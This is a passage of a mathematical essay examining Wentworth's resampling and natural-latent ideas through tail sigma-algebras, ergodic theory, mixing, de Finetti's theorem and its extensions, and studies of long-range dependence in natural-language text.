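What survives depends on the shape of the grid as well as the rules. On an infinite line, where each site has two neighbours, nothing survives at any temperature above absolute zero. A reversed stretch of the line has two ends however long it is, so a long reversal takes no more energy than a short one. On a plane, the boundary of a reversed patch gets longer as the patch grows, so larger reversals take more energy, which keeps the majority in place at low temperatures.

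### The telephone theorem

Wentworth came to resampling from an earlier result, which he named after the children's game of telephone. One of his examples is a hot toaster surrounded by layers of air. Heat reaches a distant thermometer only by passing through every layer, so each layer is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the two sides independent.

Let M₀ be the state of the toaster and M₁, M₂ and so on the states of successive layers. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can't rise as n grows or fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Let fₙ be the probabilities someone would assign to the toaster's possible states after seeing layer n. By the telephone theorem, fₙ and fₙ₊₁ become ever closer as n grows. Wentworth's slogan is that information not perfectly conserved is completely lost over a long enough distance.

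A standard convergence theorem, which Friedli and Velenik also use, makes this argument rigorous. Because the layers form a chain, the layers beyond layer n add no information about the toaster once layer n is known. So fₙ is also the best prediction from layer n and all the layers beyond it. This evidence shrinks as n grows, and by the theorem fₙ converges, with probability 1, to the best prediction from the evidence that is never lost, which here is the tail of the chain.

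Information is perfectly conserved only in the limit, as Wentworth shows with pieces of string. Someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an old one, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in each, and throws the old one away. They then repeat this with each new string, generation after generation. No string exactly matches its parent, and the average length also changes from one generation to the next. But each generation has twice as many strings, so its errors average out better. The average of the n-th generation differs from the original length by an error of variance σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ), so even after infinitely many generations it is as good as one direct measurement of the original string. If each string had only one successor, the variance would grow without limit.

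In the telephone theorem, the summary depends on the choice of layers. Layers spreading north from the toaster might carry different information from layers spreading upwards. Wentworth introduced resampling partly to find a single summary that works for every choice, and resampling provides one. If the layers don't overlap, any finite set of variables includes members of only finitely many layers, so any information that passes through infinitely many layers belongs to the tail of the whole system. Resampling conserves the tail with or without hard constraints.

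### Locality and distant independence

Wentworth's essay has two theorems about the state that resampling eventually reaches. The first, which he calls factorization, is that if each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours, like the chunks of metal in a gear, the interactions remain local once we know the conserved information. After we account for the gear's overall rotation, the rattling of one chunk should still influence distant chunks only through the metal in between.

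His proof sketch starts from the fact that, given the starting state, further resampling no longer changes the distribution of the final state. Since each variable is redrawn using only its neighbours' values, each variable in the final state depends only on its neighbours. He then applies the Hammersley–Clifford theorem to write the distribution of the whole system as a product of local terms. But the theorem requires every combination of values to have positive probability. In a finite system with a conserved quantity, the starting state rules out every combination with a different value of that quantity, so the requirement fails in exactly the cases that matter.

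A ring of coloured sites shows that the gap is real. Each site is red, green or blue, neighbours always differ, and all allowed colourings are equally likely. Going clockwise, each step moves either forward or backward through the cycle red, green, blue, red. A site can change colour only when its two neighbours match, and the change swaps a forward step with the backward step next to it, so the number of forward steps minus the number of backward steps never changes. Each site still depends only on its neighbours, as the sketch requires. If we cut the ring at two sites and know their colours, the two arcs are independent. But locality fails once we also know the conserved number, because extra forward steps in one arc then mean fewer in the other, however long the arcs are.

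Wentworth has since said that his proof of this theorem is incorrect, but the theory of Gibbs measures supplies a correct version for infinite systems without hard constraints. Friedli and Velenik prove that conditioning on the tail almost surely gives a distribution that obeys the same rules for finite blocks as the original. So if the rules for a block depended only on its immediate neighbours before conditioning, they still do afterwards.

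Wentworth cares more about the other theorem, which states that parts of the system that are far apart become independent given everything resampling conserves. His proof sketch uses the locality theorem to carry the layers of the telephone argument over to the resampled state, so it has the same gap.

Here the rigorous version is better than the original. Conditioning on the tail gives a pure phase, and a Gibbs measure is pure exactly when it has short-range correlations. This means that for any event A and any tolerance, however small, we can draw a box so large that every event B outside it satisfies

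|P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)| ≤ tolerance.

As the box grows, the best prediction of A from everything outside the box converges to the best prediction from the tail alone, so someone who already knows the tail gains less and less from observing distant variables. This result doesn't require choosing a sequence of layers or assuming that interactions are local, and the same argument works for any infinite list of variables. However, A has to stay fixed while the box grows, and the argument doesn't establish how large the box has to be.

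Neither theorem needs much correction, then, for an infinite system without hard constraints. The sketches mainly lacked that condition and a precise meaning for "the state after infinitely many steps". The projection argument provides that meaning. As the number of steps grows, the expected value of any feature, given the starting state, converges to the best prediction of that feature from the conserved information.

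### How small is the summary?

Leon Lang, who later formalised some of Wentworth's mathematics, raised a different objection in the discussion of the essay. The independence theorem proves that distant parts are independent given a summary that contains all the conserved information. It doesn't show that the summary is small, and Lang pointed out that the essay makes no attempt to find a small one in any realistic setting. He added that we should often expect the conserved information in an infinite system to be infinite.

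By that measure, the theorems don't establish the first claim of Wentworth's hypothesis, which requires a small summary. The telephone theorem can't show that the summary is small, because it also applies to a chain in which every layer copies the previous one in full. Locality doesn't guarantee a small summary either. Consider an infinite stack of Ising sheets that don't interact with each other, at a temperature below critical. Every site has only four neighbours, but each sheet keeps its own bit, so infinitely many bits survive.

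Less contrived models also behave this way. Friedli and Velenik describe Gibbs measures of the three-dimensional Ising model at low temperatures in which the upper half of the system points one way and the lower half points the other. The boundary between the halves can lie at any height, so the model has infinitely many phases, whereas the two-dimensional model has only two. They also note that, for Gibbs measures in general, the space of possible mixtures is often infinite-dimensional.

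Small summaries do exist. A flat magnet with infinitely many sites keeps one bit, and a bent coin keeps one number. But we learned each of these facts by studying the particular model. Wentworth originally wrote that the first claim of his hypothesis was basically proven. He later agreed that he had been overexcited, and that he had inferred "low-dimensional" from "carried by exact constraints" using intuitions from physics that arguably don't hold in general.

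### Which limit comes first

The number of variables and the number of resampling steps both go to infinity, and the result depends on which limit we take first. Wentworth noticed this but left it unresolved, hoping a mathematician would sort it out.

Consider an Ising model below its critical temperature, on a square box with L sites along each side and nothing outside it. If we fix L and let the resampling run forever, nothing survives, because every arrangement of a finite box is possible. If we make the box infinite first, the direction of the magnetisation survives forever. These two results don't determine what happens in a large but finite box after a long but finite time.

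To reverse its majority, the box has to pass through arrangements in which a boundary between up and down regions stretches from one side to the other. Such a boundary separates at least L pairs of neighbours. With the earlier odds of 100 to 1, each disagreeing pair makes an arrangement less likely by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. But the boundary can take many different paths, which reduces the factor to about 1.64 for each unit of L. In 1996, Cesi, Guadagni, Martinelli and Schonmann proved that at every temperature below critical, the survival time grows exponentially with L, at the rate set by the boundary's factor at that temperature. For a box of side 100, the total factor is about 4 × 10²¹, ignoring corrections that grow more slowly.

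We can therefore take both limits together, as long as the number of steps grows more slowly than this exponential. In a large enough box, the original bit will still survive L³ or L¹⁰ steps of resampling. But the bent coin's bias survives only while the number of steps is small compared with the square of the number of flips. In the infinite limit the bit and the bias are both permanent, so the limit again separates information that survives from information that doesn't, but it hides how much longer the bit lasts in a finite system.

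It can also discard too much. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a metre away, but noise erases that information long before it could affect another galaxy. If we count only what survives to infinity, we exclude the speed of every actual gear, unless we replace the gear with an imaginary one that has infinitely many patches.

By 2023, Wentworth considered the reliance on infinite limits the most immediate shortcoming of these results, and he proposed a finite alternative in *The Lightcone Theorem*. A resampler starts in equilibrium and runs for T rounds, never redrawing two neighbours in the same round, so influence spreads by at most one link per round. If two groups of variables are at least 2T links apart, only the starting state can have affected both, so they are exactly independent given that state.

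In the box of side 100, after 20 rounds, any regions at least 40 links apart are independent given the starting state. Opposite corners are 198 links apart, so after more than 99 rounds no two regions are far enough apart for the theorem to apply, although the majority direction lasts far longer. The starting state is also too detailed to serve as a summary, since it has as many variables as the system itself. Wentworth proposed keeping only the part of it that affects the probabilities of the later state, but *The Lightcone Theorem* leaves open how to approximate that part or write it down efficiently. Wentworth and Lorell later placed conditions directly on each agent's latents instead.

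## Is information that lasts the same as information that never changes?

In an infinite system without hard constraints, resampling conserves the tail, which consists of the questions we can still answer after ignoring any finite set of variables. "Stable" could also have the stricter meaning of never changing, as a die's bias stays the same from one roll to the next. Probability theorists have a precise definition of information that never changes when the variables form a sequence in time, and it can include less than the tail.

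### Questions that don't need a clock

A process X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on is *stationary* if every pattern is as likely at one position as at any other. The *invariant sigma-algebra* is the collection of yes-or-no questions whose answers stay the same when we shift the process in time by deleting the first value and renumbering the rest. For a sequence of coin flips, it includes "Do more than 60% of the flips land heads in the long run?" but not "Did the first flip land heads?"

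Every invariant question is also a tail question. If deleting the first value never changes the answer, deleting the first n values doesn't either, for any n, so we can work out the answer from the values after Xₙ. Any finite set of variables lies among the first n for some n, so we can work out the answer without that set.

Information can last without being invariant. Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose between the sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Any single value, together with its position, reveals which sequence we chose, so the tail contains one bit. But shifting either sequence by one position gives the other, so an invariant question must have the same answer for both. We therefore know the answer before the flip, and the invariant sigma-algebra contains no information. Someone who starts watching partway through can predict every later value, but can't tell how the sequence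 began without knowing how many values they missed.

Resampling keeps this bit because each value's neighbours determine that value. The same thing can happen without hard constraints. Suppose neighbouring sites in the two-dimensional Ising model tend to point in opposite directions. If we colour the grid like a chessboard and swap the labels "up" and "down" on the black squares, we get the ordinary Ising model. One bit therefore survives below the same critical temperature, and it records whether the black or the white sites mostly point up. Shifting the grid by one site flips this bit.

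People have concepts for information that stays roughly the same, such as a region's climate, and for information that changes with the date, such as the season. A criterion that accepted only invariant information would discard the season. Tables of data also have a repeating structure. If we read a five-column table row by row, every fifth entry comes from the same column. *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) argues that the resulting dependence between entries is periodic and does not vanish as the entries get farther apart.

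### Ergodic decomposition

A stationary process is *ergodic* if the answer to every invariant question is certain in advance. By the ergodic theorem, the proportion of places where a given string appears converges with probability 1 in any stationary process with a countable set of symbols. The process is ergodic exactly when these long-run proportions are the same in every run. The alternating process is ergodic, because half of its values are 1 in either sequence. A bent coin of unknown bias is not ergodic, because the proportion of heads differs from run to run.

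Every stationary process is a unique mixture of ergodic processes, and the invariant information identifies which of them produced a given run. For the bent coin, these components are coins of known bias. Tail information can split a process further, as when it separates a magnet's pure phases. It also separates the two sequences of the alternating process, but the ergodic decomposition does not, because neither sequence is stationary by itself.

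In *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, Dębowski (2017) illustrates the decomposition with a book taken at random from a library. The frequencies of words such as "bijection" and "fossil" show whether the book is about mathematics or palaeontology. If the book went on forever without changing topic, the topic would be invariant information.

A topic may need infinitely many bits to describe. In Dębowski's *Santa Fe process*, someone flips a fair coin infinitely many times and fixes the list of results. Each entry in the text states the k-th result for a randomly chosen number k. If the chance of picking k is proportional to 1/k², a text of n entries reveals roughly the first √n results. Every result eventually appears and none ever changes, so even the stricter definition doesn't guarantee a small summary.

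### What each kind of mixing erases

Let A and B be events, and let Bₙ be the event that B happens n steps later. A stationary process is ergodic if and only if, for every choice of A and B, the average of P(A and B₁), P(A and B₂), …, P(A and Bₙ) tends to P(A) × P(B) as n grows. Ergodicity rules out permanent differences between runs, but it allows a process to cycle forever. In the alternating process, let A and B both be the event that the first value is 1. Then P(A and Bₙ) is 1/2 when n is even and 0 when n is odd. This probability does not converge, but its average tends to 1/4, as ergodicity requires.

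A process is *mixing* if P(A and Bₙ) itself tends to P(A) × P(B), without any averaging. This erases clocks of every period. (A slightly weaker condition, weak mixing, also erases clocks but lets dependence return at increasingly rare times.)

Mixing requires the difference to shrink to zero for each choice of B separately. A trivial tail requires it to shrink to zero simultaneously for all events that depend only on values after step n, which is the condition for a pure phase with time in place of distance. This rules out information that mixing can allow, which is contained in the whole distant record but not in any distant passage of fixed length. A trivial tail implies mixing, and mixing implies ergodicity. For exchangeable data, the tail and the invariant sigma-algebra coincide, so clocks can't arise.

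### Harmonic functions

In a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the current one, we can find both kinds of information by solving equations. A function of the state is *harmonic* if its value always equals its expected value after the next step. Suppose a gambler makes fair £1 bets until they have either £10 or nothing. With £n, their chance of finishing with £10 is n/10, which is a harmonic function. With £3 the chance is 30%, and after one more bet it will be 20% or 40%, which average to 30%.

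"Does the gambler finish with £10?" is an invariant question because skipping the first bet doesn't change the answer. For any invariant question, the probability of "yes" given the current state is a bounded harmonic function. Conversely, a bounded harmonic function has zero expected change at each step of a run, so it converges along the run by a theorem of Joseph Doob. The limit is invariant because it doesn't depend on where we begin reading.

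Tail questions can also depend on the time, so they correspond to functions h(x, n) of the state and the step number, called *space-time harmonic* functions. The value h(x, n) must equal the expected value of h at the next state and step n + 1. For the alternating chain, we can set h to 1 when x + n is even and 0 when it is odd. Each step changes both x and n by one, so h stays the same. If h depends only on x, the condition becomes h(0) = h(1), so h must be constant.

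In a stationary chain with finitely many states, the only information in the tail is which group of states the chain can't leave and, if that group has a cycle, the chain's position in the cycle. Lin and Tegmark (2016) proved in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* that if there is one group and no cycle, the mutual information between the chain's states at two times falls exponentially as the times move apart. If there are separate groups or cycles, a constant amount of mutual information can remain however far apart the times are.

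### When the tail contains everything

The tail is least selective when a process has zero *entropy rate*, meaning that the whole past determines the next value. Suppose such a process has finitely many possible values. The values up to yesterday determine today's, but the values up to the day before determine yesterday's, so we don't need yesterday's. We can repeat this argument as often as we like, so the distant past determines today's value. The entropy rate is the same when we read the process backwards, so the distant future determines it too. The tail therefore contains every question about the process.

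The alternating process is a simple example, but zero-entropy processes can also be mixing. One comes from the *horocycle flow*, a deterministic motion on a closed surface that is saddle-shaped at every point, with the same curvature everywhere. Each state is an arrow on the surface, which slides sideways along a curve called a horocycle. Results that Ostap Parasyuk published in 1953 imply that this motion is mixing, and Boris Gurevich proved in 1961 that it has zero entropy. The entropy is zero because relabelling each state, by moving its arrow straight ahead a suitable distance, turns the flow into the same flow at twice the speed. Relabelling can't change the entropy rate, but doubling the speed must double it, so the rate, which is finite, has to be zero.

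Suppose we divide the arrows into two groups and record a 0 or a 1 each second to show which group the moving arrow is in. Any two passages of fixed length become almost independent when they are far enough apart. But the complete distant record determines every digit, so if we erase any finite number of digits and redraw them all at once, we get back exactly what we erased. Redrawing more digits at a time gave a stricter test for the check digits of payment cards, but it makes no difference here, and the tail gives us no way to distinguish concepts from details.

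Vladimir Rokhlin and Yakov Sinai showed how general this problem is. In a stationary process with finitely many values, the tail consists of exactly those yes-or-no questions whose answers form a zero-entropy sequence when we repeat the question at every step. The tail therefore includes anything that someone with unlimited records could predict, however random it looks to everyone else. Pseudorandom data raise the same difficulty.

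The answer depends on how much of the past an observer can read. Suppose the observer reads w consecutive digits, the last of them from n steps ago. If w stays fixed while n grows, mixing reduces their information about today's digit to zero. If n stays fixed while w grows, they eventually learn today's digit almost perfectly. A criterion for concepts that real minds could share should use the first limit, since no mind has infinite memory.

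We can solve the problem by disturbing the motion itself. If the arrow has a fixed chance, however small, of jumping to a completely random state at each step, the tail becomes trivial. Measurement error is not enough, because Hillel Furstenberg proved in 1967 that if we add independent random errors to the readings of a zero-entropy process, an infinite record still determines all the true values.

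### The gas again

Wentworth and Lorell use the temperature of a gas as a standard example of a concept that different agents should share. At equilibrium, widely separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, and their detailed states are independent once we know that temperature. We can also ask what information about the gas lasts over time.

In an isolated box of gas that obeys classical mechanics, the exact positions and velocities of the molecules at one moment determine them at every other moment. If each variable in our process is the exact state at one time, the tail therefore contains the full history of the gas, including every collision. The invariant sigma-algebra contains the total energy and, if the gas is ergodic at each energy, nothing else. For a known number of molecules in a known volume, the energy fixes the temperature, so the stricter definition picks out the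 concept we want without the molecular detail that the tail keeps.

If we record the state with finite precision, the two definitions can agree. For some idealised gases of hard balls, mathematicians have proved that the tail of any such record is trivial once we fix the conserved quantities. Because collisions magnify tiny differences, each new reading adds information that even an infinitely long record of earlier readings did not contain. Limiting precision is enough to remove the details of these gases from the tail, but for the horocycle flow we also had to limit the observer's memory.

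### How far does text mix?

We have no equations of motion for text, so we have to measure the dependence directly. A book also ends, so we can only see how the dependence changes over distances shorter than the book.

Lin and Tegmark plotted the mutual information between two characters against the distance between them, for English and French text. The information fell roughly as a power of the distance, much more slowly than the exponential fall of a finite Markov chain. They explained how this could happen with a toy grammar that repeatedly replaces each symbol with several new ones. The number of generations back to two symbols' common ancestor grows only with the logarithm of the distance between them. Each generation weakens the correlation by a constant factor, so the correlation falls as a power of the distance. However, Lin and Tegmark noted that poems seemed to dominate the long-range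 information in their French sample, and web-style markup in their Wikipedia sample. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reproduced their Wikipedia result but expressed doubt that ordinary text behaves the same way.

Later measurements confirm that the dependence is long-ranged, but they give different rates of decay. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the information between characters in a large collection of web pages falls as distance to the power −0.12, so the distance has to grow about 320-fold for the information to halve. In Wikipedia, the paper found signs of a sharper fall beyond about 1,000 characters. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measured correlations between tokens, the words and word fragments that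 language models process. These correlations fell almost in inverse proportion to distance, although in Wikipedia articles that rate held only up to about 32 tokens.

Mixing requires the information to fall to zero, which is harder to establish. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) fitted their measurements with a power law plus a constant, then subtracted the constant as an estimation error. Limited samples do cause such an error, but a constant amount of information would also remain at every distance if every book kept to its own topic forever. By subtracting the constant, they assumed that pairs of tokens eventually become independent, so their fit can't be used to test whether they do.

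Pairs also miss information that only longer passages contain. Chen and colleagues used language models to estimate the mutual information between adjacent blocks of text, and found that it grows as a power of the block length. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) extended the measurements to documents of up to 131,008 tokens. The exponents were between 0.60 and 0.66 for books and between 0.56 and 0.63 for scientific documents, so doubling the length of both blocks multiplies the information they share by about 1.5. Lufkin and colleagues found no distance at which earlier text stopped helping the models predict what came next.

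This growth is evidence that, over the measured range, the information one half of a book gives about the other can't be reduced to a short list of facts. For a bent coin, doubling both blocks adds only about half a bit, because the blocks share only evidence about one number, the coin's bias. Lufkin and colleagues cite an argument by William Bialek and others that no model with a fixed, finite number of parameters can produce power-law growth.

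Power-law growth in shared information doesn't settle whether any of that information would last forever. The Santa Fe process has this growth, and *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) notes that most of the process's shared information comes from identifying its permanent component. But in *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks* (2011), Dębowski used an infinite alphabet to construct mixing processes with the same kind of growth, and mixing processes have no permanent component.

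Some evidence suggests that a permanent topic can't explain all the information that lasts through a text. When Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier text into chunks and shuffled all but the nearest one, the earlier text became less useful for prediction, although every chunk would still have revealed the topic. Part of that loss may have occurred because the models had learned from unshuffled text. Scheibner and colleagues considered a model in which words depend on each other only through a variable shared by the whole document. This model could match their measurements only if the words had less than half a bit of entropy per character once that variable was known, which would require each topic to have a very narrow vocabulary.

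## When does symmetry in the data guarantee a hidden parameter?

The tail can contain the kind of fact that people have words for, but it can also contain a clock or every digit of a zero-entropy process. The flips of a bent coin avoid both problems, because reordering them doesn't change their probability. If an infinite sequence has this symmetry, we can prove that it has a hidden parameter and that resampling conserves exactly that parameter, even if we know nothing about where the sequence came from.

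### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence of variables is *exchangeable* if reordering any finite number of them leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. Flips of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable, since heads-heads-tails is as likely as tails-heads-heads. The alternating process is not exchangeable, because it can begin 0, 1, 0 but never 0, 0, 1.

In 1928 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails behaves like the flips of a coin with an unknown bias. We can always reproduce its probabilities in two stages, by picking a bias p at random and then flipping a coin with that bias forever. The probability of a particular sequence of n flips with h heads is the average of

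p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h)

over the possible values of p, and only one distribution for p gives the right answer for every sequence. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem to much more general kinds of value, with an entire probability distribution in place of p. Some restriction is necessary, because Lester Dubins and David Freedman constructed an exotic space of values for which the theorem fails.

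Bob's tally rule is a good test because Bob never specifies a bias. For a coin, he gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 and heads-tails-heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, and both come to 1/12. His probability for any sequence of a given length depends only on the number of heads, so his predictions are exchangeable, and de Finetti's theorem guarantees a hidden bias. Kim (2025) derives the distribution of this bias in *Backwards Martingales and Exchangeability*. Every head count from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1), so as n grows, the proportion of heads becomes equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Alice would start from the same assumption about a coin's bias.

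We can therefore recover Alice's latent, and her initial beliefs about it, from Bob's predictions alone. As Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) explain in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, people have long used the theorem to defend the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. Someone with symmetric beliefs about the observable flips is already committed to beliefs about an unobservable bias.

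### Forgetting the order

The usual modern proof gradually discards information about the order of the flips. Suppose we know that h of the first n flips were heads, and we know the result of every later flip, but we don't know the order of the first n. By symmetry, every arrangement of the first n flips with h heads is equally likely, so the probability that the first flip was heads is h/n.

As n grows, we forget the order of a longer stretch of flips, so our evidence shrinks. Predictions from shrinking evidence form a *reverse martingale*, which converges with probability 1 by the same theorem that makes the telephone argument rigorous. The predictions here are the proportions h/n, so the proportion of heads converges to some limit p.

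Now consider the first two flips. Given the same evidence, the probability that both were heads is

h(h − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

as if we were picking two of the n flips without putting the first one back. When n is large, subtracting 1 makes almost no difference, so this probability converges to p × p. The same calculation works for any fixed number of flips and any pattern of heads and tails. Given p, the flips are therefore independent, and each has probability p of landing heads.

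*Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem* (Freer, 2026) describes a version of the theorem written for a computer proof checker, with three separate proofs. All three need only a weaker symmetry, in which we may skip entries but not reorder them. Any five entries, kept in their original order, must have the same joint distribution as any other five, and likewise for every other number. An infinite sequence with this symmetry is also exchangeable.

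### Three collections of questions become one

The proof suggests comparing the tail and the invariant sigma-algebra with a third collection of questions, the *exchangeable sigma-algebra*. It contains the questions whose answers don't change when we reorder finitely many variables. Suppose we keep a running score of coin flips, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. "Does the score return to zero infinitely often?" is an exchangeable question, because reordering the first n flips leaves every score from the n-th on unchanged. It is not a tail question, since changing the first flip from heads to tails lowers every later score by 2.

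Hewitt and Savage proved that if the draws are independent and come from one known distribution, the answer to every question of this kind is certain in advance. For example, the score is certain to return to zero infinitely often if the coin is fair, and certain not to otherwise. If we don't know whether a coin is fair or lands heads 75% of the time, we can find out from whether the score keeps returning to zero, or from the long-run proportion of heads.

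This argument works for every infinite exchangeable sequence that obeys de Finetti's theorem. Given the hidden distribution, the draws are independent and identically distributed, so by the Hewitt–Savage law every exchangeable event has probability zero or one. We can recover the hidden distribution from the long-run proportions, which stay the same if we delete the first value. The invariant, tail and exchangeable sigma-algebras therefore agree, apart from events of probability zero, and each contains exactly the information in the hidden distribution. Potaptchik, Roy and Schrittesser (2023), in *De Finetti's theorem and the existence of regular conditional distributions*, use this agreement to identify exactly which exchangeable sequences obey the theorem, whatever kind of values they take.

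The agreement depends on the draws having the same distribution as well as being independent. Suppose the first flip is fair and every later one uses a two-tailed coin. The event "there is exactly one head" is exchangeable and has probability 1/2, but the tail is trivial by Kolmogorov's zero-one law. Aldous and Pitman (1979), in *On the Zero-one Law for Exchangeable Events*, looked for conditions that rule out such cases and found one that is necessary and sufficient when the variables take finitely many values.

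### What happens to one redrawn flip

Redrawing one flip of an infinite exchangeable sequence can't change the long-run proportion of heads, so the hidden bias survives.

Only p survives resampling. Given p, the flips are independent, so if we can answer a question without the first flip, and can also answer it without the second, we can answer it without either. By repeating this step, we can show that the question doesn't depend on any finite set of flips. The information that survives therefore belongs to the tail, which contains only p. For general infinite systems we had to exclude hard constraints, but here we don't, because an infinite exchangeable sequence can't contain a constraint like the one that fixes the check digit of a payment card.

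The surviving information is also easy to find. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) uses the example of a coin that lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, with both biases equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 75% coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so any ten flips with seven heads give odds of 81 to 1. This is the clearest case for Wentworth's proposal, because the coin's bias is the only information that survives and can be inferred from almost any batch of flips, while everything else about a flip is specific to that flip.

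### A pack of cards

With finitely many variables, the theorem can fail. Suppose we draw both balls from an urn that contains one red ball and one blue ball. Red-blue and blue-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. The two balls never match, but if they were independent draws given some random probability p of red, their chance of matching would be the average of p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2.

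In a shuffled pack of cards, any 51 cards determine the missing one, so resampling one card at a time conserves the complete order of the pack, about 226 bits, even though the symmetry makes that order irrelevant. The same problem arose with payment card numbers.

However, a few cards drawn from a large pack are nearly independent. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman quantified this in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Suppose we have n exchangeable variables with c possible values each, and we look at k of them. Some mixture of independent draws gives every event a probability within ck/n of the correct one. For the first 10 of 1,000 exchangeable flips, the error is at most 2 percentage points. If the number of possible values is unlimited, the bound becomes k(k − 1)/(2n), or 4.5 percentage points for the same n and k.

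The k² in the second bound comes from the birthday problem. If we draw 23 balls without replacement from an urn of 365 numbered balls, no number can repeat. If we put each ball back before drawing the next, the chance of a repeat is about 51%. Diaconis and Freedman proved that no other mixture of independent draws approximates drawing without replacement more closely, so for every mixture, the probability of some event is off by at least 51 percentage points. If the 365 balls had only two colours and no numbers, the error for 23 draws would be at most 13 points.

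Newer versions of the theorem measure the error by *relative entropy*, which here is the average evidence, in bits, that the draws provide for their true distribution and against the mixture that approximates it. Lampros Gavalakis and Ioannis Kontoyiannis proved the first such bound for coin flips in *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (2021). For 10 flips out of 1,000, it allows an error of about 5 bits, which is too large to be useful. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, 2023) lowered this to under 0.05 bits. Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis later lowered it to about 0.00007 bits, which implies that no event's probability is wrong by more than half a percentage point. Gavalakis and colleagues also proved a bound for values of any kind, which is about 0.07 bits in this example.

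In most of these results, the proportion of heads among all n flips replaces the hidden bias. Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2022), in *Information in probability*, used the same construction for variables with any finite number of values. We could therefore calculate the finite version of the parameter from the data if we had all of it.

Even a sequence with no symmetry contains subsequences that are almost exchangeable. Trotter and Winkler proved that if the number of possible values is fixed, every long enough sequence has a subsequence of any chosen length that is as close as we like to a mixture of independent draws. In the alternating process, we can take every second value, since these are either all 0 or all 1. But because we choose the subsequence, we may learn little about the rest of the sequence from what the chosen values have in common.

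### Tables of people and films

Suppose a table has a row for each person and a column for each film, with a 1 where the person liked the film and a 0 elsewhere. The order of the people and the order of the films are arbitrary, so we can reorder whole rows or whole columns. But swapping two single entries might attribute one person's opinion to somebody else.

David Aldous and Douglas Hoover found the general form of infinite tables with this symmetry, as Diaconis and Janson (2007) describe in *Graph limits and exchangeable random graphs*. Each row gets a random number u between 0 and 1, each column gets a random number v, and each cell contains a 1 with probability W(u, v), where W is a fixed function. Every table with the symmetry is a mixture of tables made this way. The hidden structure therefore consists of a type for each person, a type for each film and a rule for combining them.

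What survives resampling depends on how much we redraw. If we redraw one entry, we can still infer the person's type from their responses to other films, so their type survives and facts about their taste are stable. If we redraw an entire row, we get a new person with a new type, and only the types of the films and the rule survive.

The numbers have no meaning, since we can relabel the types and adjust W to match. Hoover proved that this is the only ambiguity. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) also points out that de Finetti's theorem identifies the bias with a proportion we can measure, whereas the Aldous–Hoover theorem doesn't link its hidden elements to the data in this way. For networks, *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* (2013) describes a partial remedy, which is to use the network's table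 of links as an estimate of W.

Networks also show that the symmetry can be a stronger assumption than it seems. According to *Sparse graphs using exchangeable random measures* (2014), an exchangeable random network is either dense or empty. For example, if any two people have the same fixed chance of being friends, doubling the population roughly doubles everybody's number of friends, which doesn't happen with real friendships. The order in which we list people in a finite network is arbitrary, but we can't assume that the network is part of an infinite exchangeable one.

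### Summaries that determine a parameter

Weather has less symmetry than coin flips, since rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely. But we might think that the probability of a string of days depends only on the first day's weather and the number of each kind of transition. With S for sun and R for rain, the strings SSRRSR and SRRSSR both start with S and contain one SS, two SRs, one RR and one RS. A sequence is *Markov exchangeable*, a form of partial exchangeability, if any two strings with the same first state and the same transition counts have equal probability.

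Diaconis and Freedman extended de Finetti's theorem to this symmetry. Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, gives the version for stationary sequences. Every stationary sequence with this symmetry is a mixture of Markov chains, and the hidden parameter is a table of transition probabilities, such as the chance of rain after sun. Zaman also proved that a short run of consecutive values from a long but finite sequence of this kind is nearly a mixture of Markov chains.

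With this weaker symmetry, the tail can again contain more than the parameter. For example, the alternating process is Markov exchangeable and we know its transition table in advance, but its tail still contains one bit.

The head count and the transition counts are both *sufficient* summaries, meaning that once we know the summary, the rest of the data gives no further information about the parameter. Diaconis and Freedman developed this idea into a general method. We choose a summary, treat all data with the same summary as equally likely, and work out which mixtures are possible.

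Applying the recipe to the velocities in a gas leads to temperature. Suppose the joint probability of the velocities depends only on the sum of their squares, which is proportional to the total kinetic energy if the molecules are identical. Diaconis and Freedman proved that any small number of the velocities then behave almost like independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The only hidden parameter is the width of the curve, which corresponds to the temperature.

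If we assumed only that the velocities were exchangeable, the hidden parameter could be a curve of any shape. The extra symmetry reduces it to one number. This partly answers Lang's objection that conserved information need not fit into a small summary, since in this case the symmetry makes the summary small.

### One parameter for each cause

Patient records from many hospitals have two layers of symmetry. The order of the hospitals is arbitrary, and so is the order of the patients within each. *An Aldous-Hoover type representation for row exchangeable arrays* (2025) studies tables of this kind. If we apply de Finetti's theorem twice, we find that each hospital has its own hidden distribution, and that these distributions behave like independent draws from a distribution of distributions.

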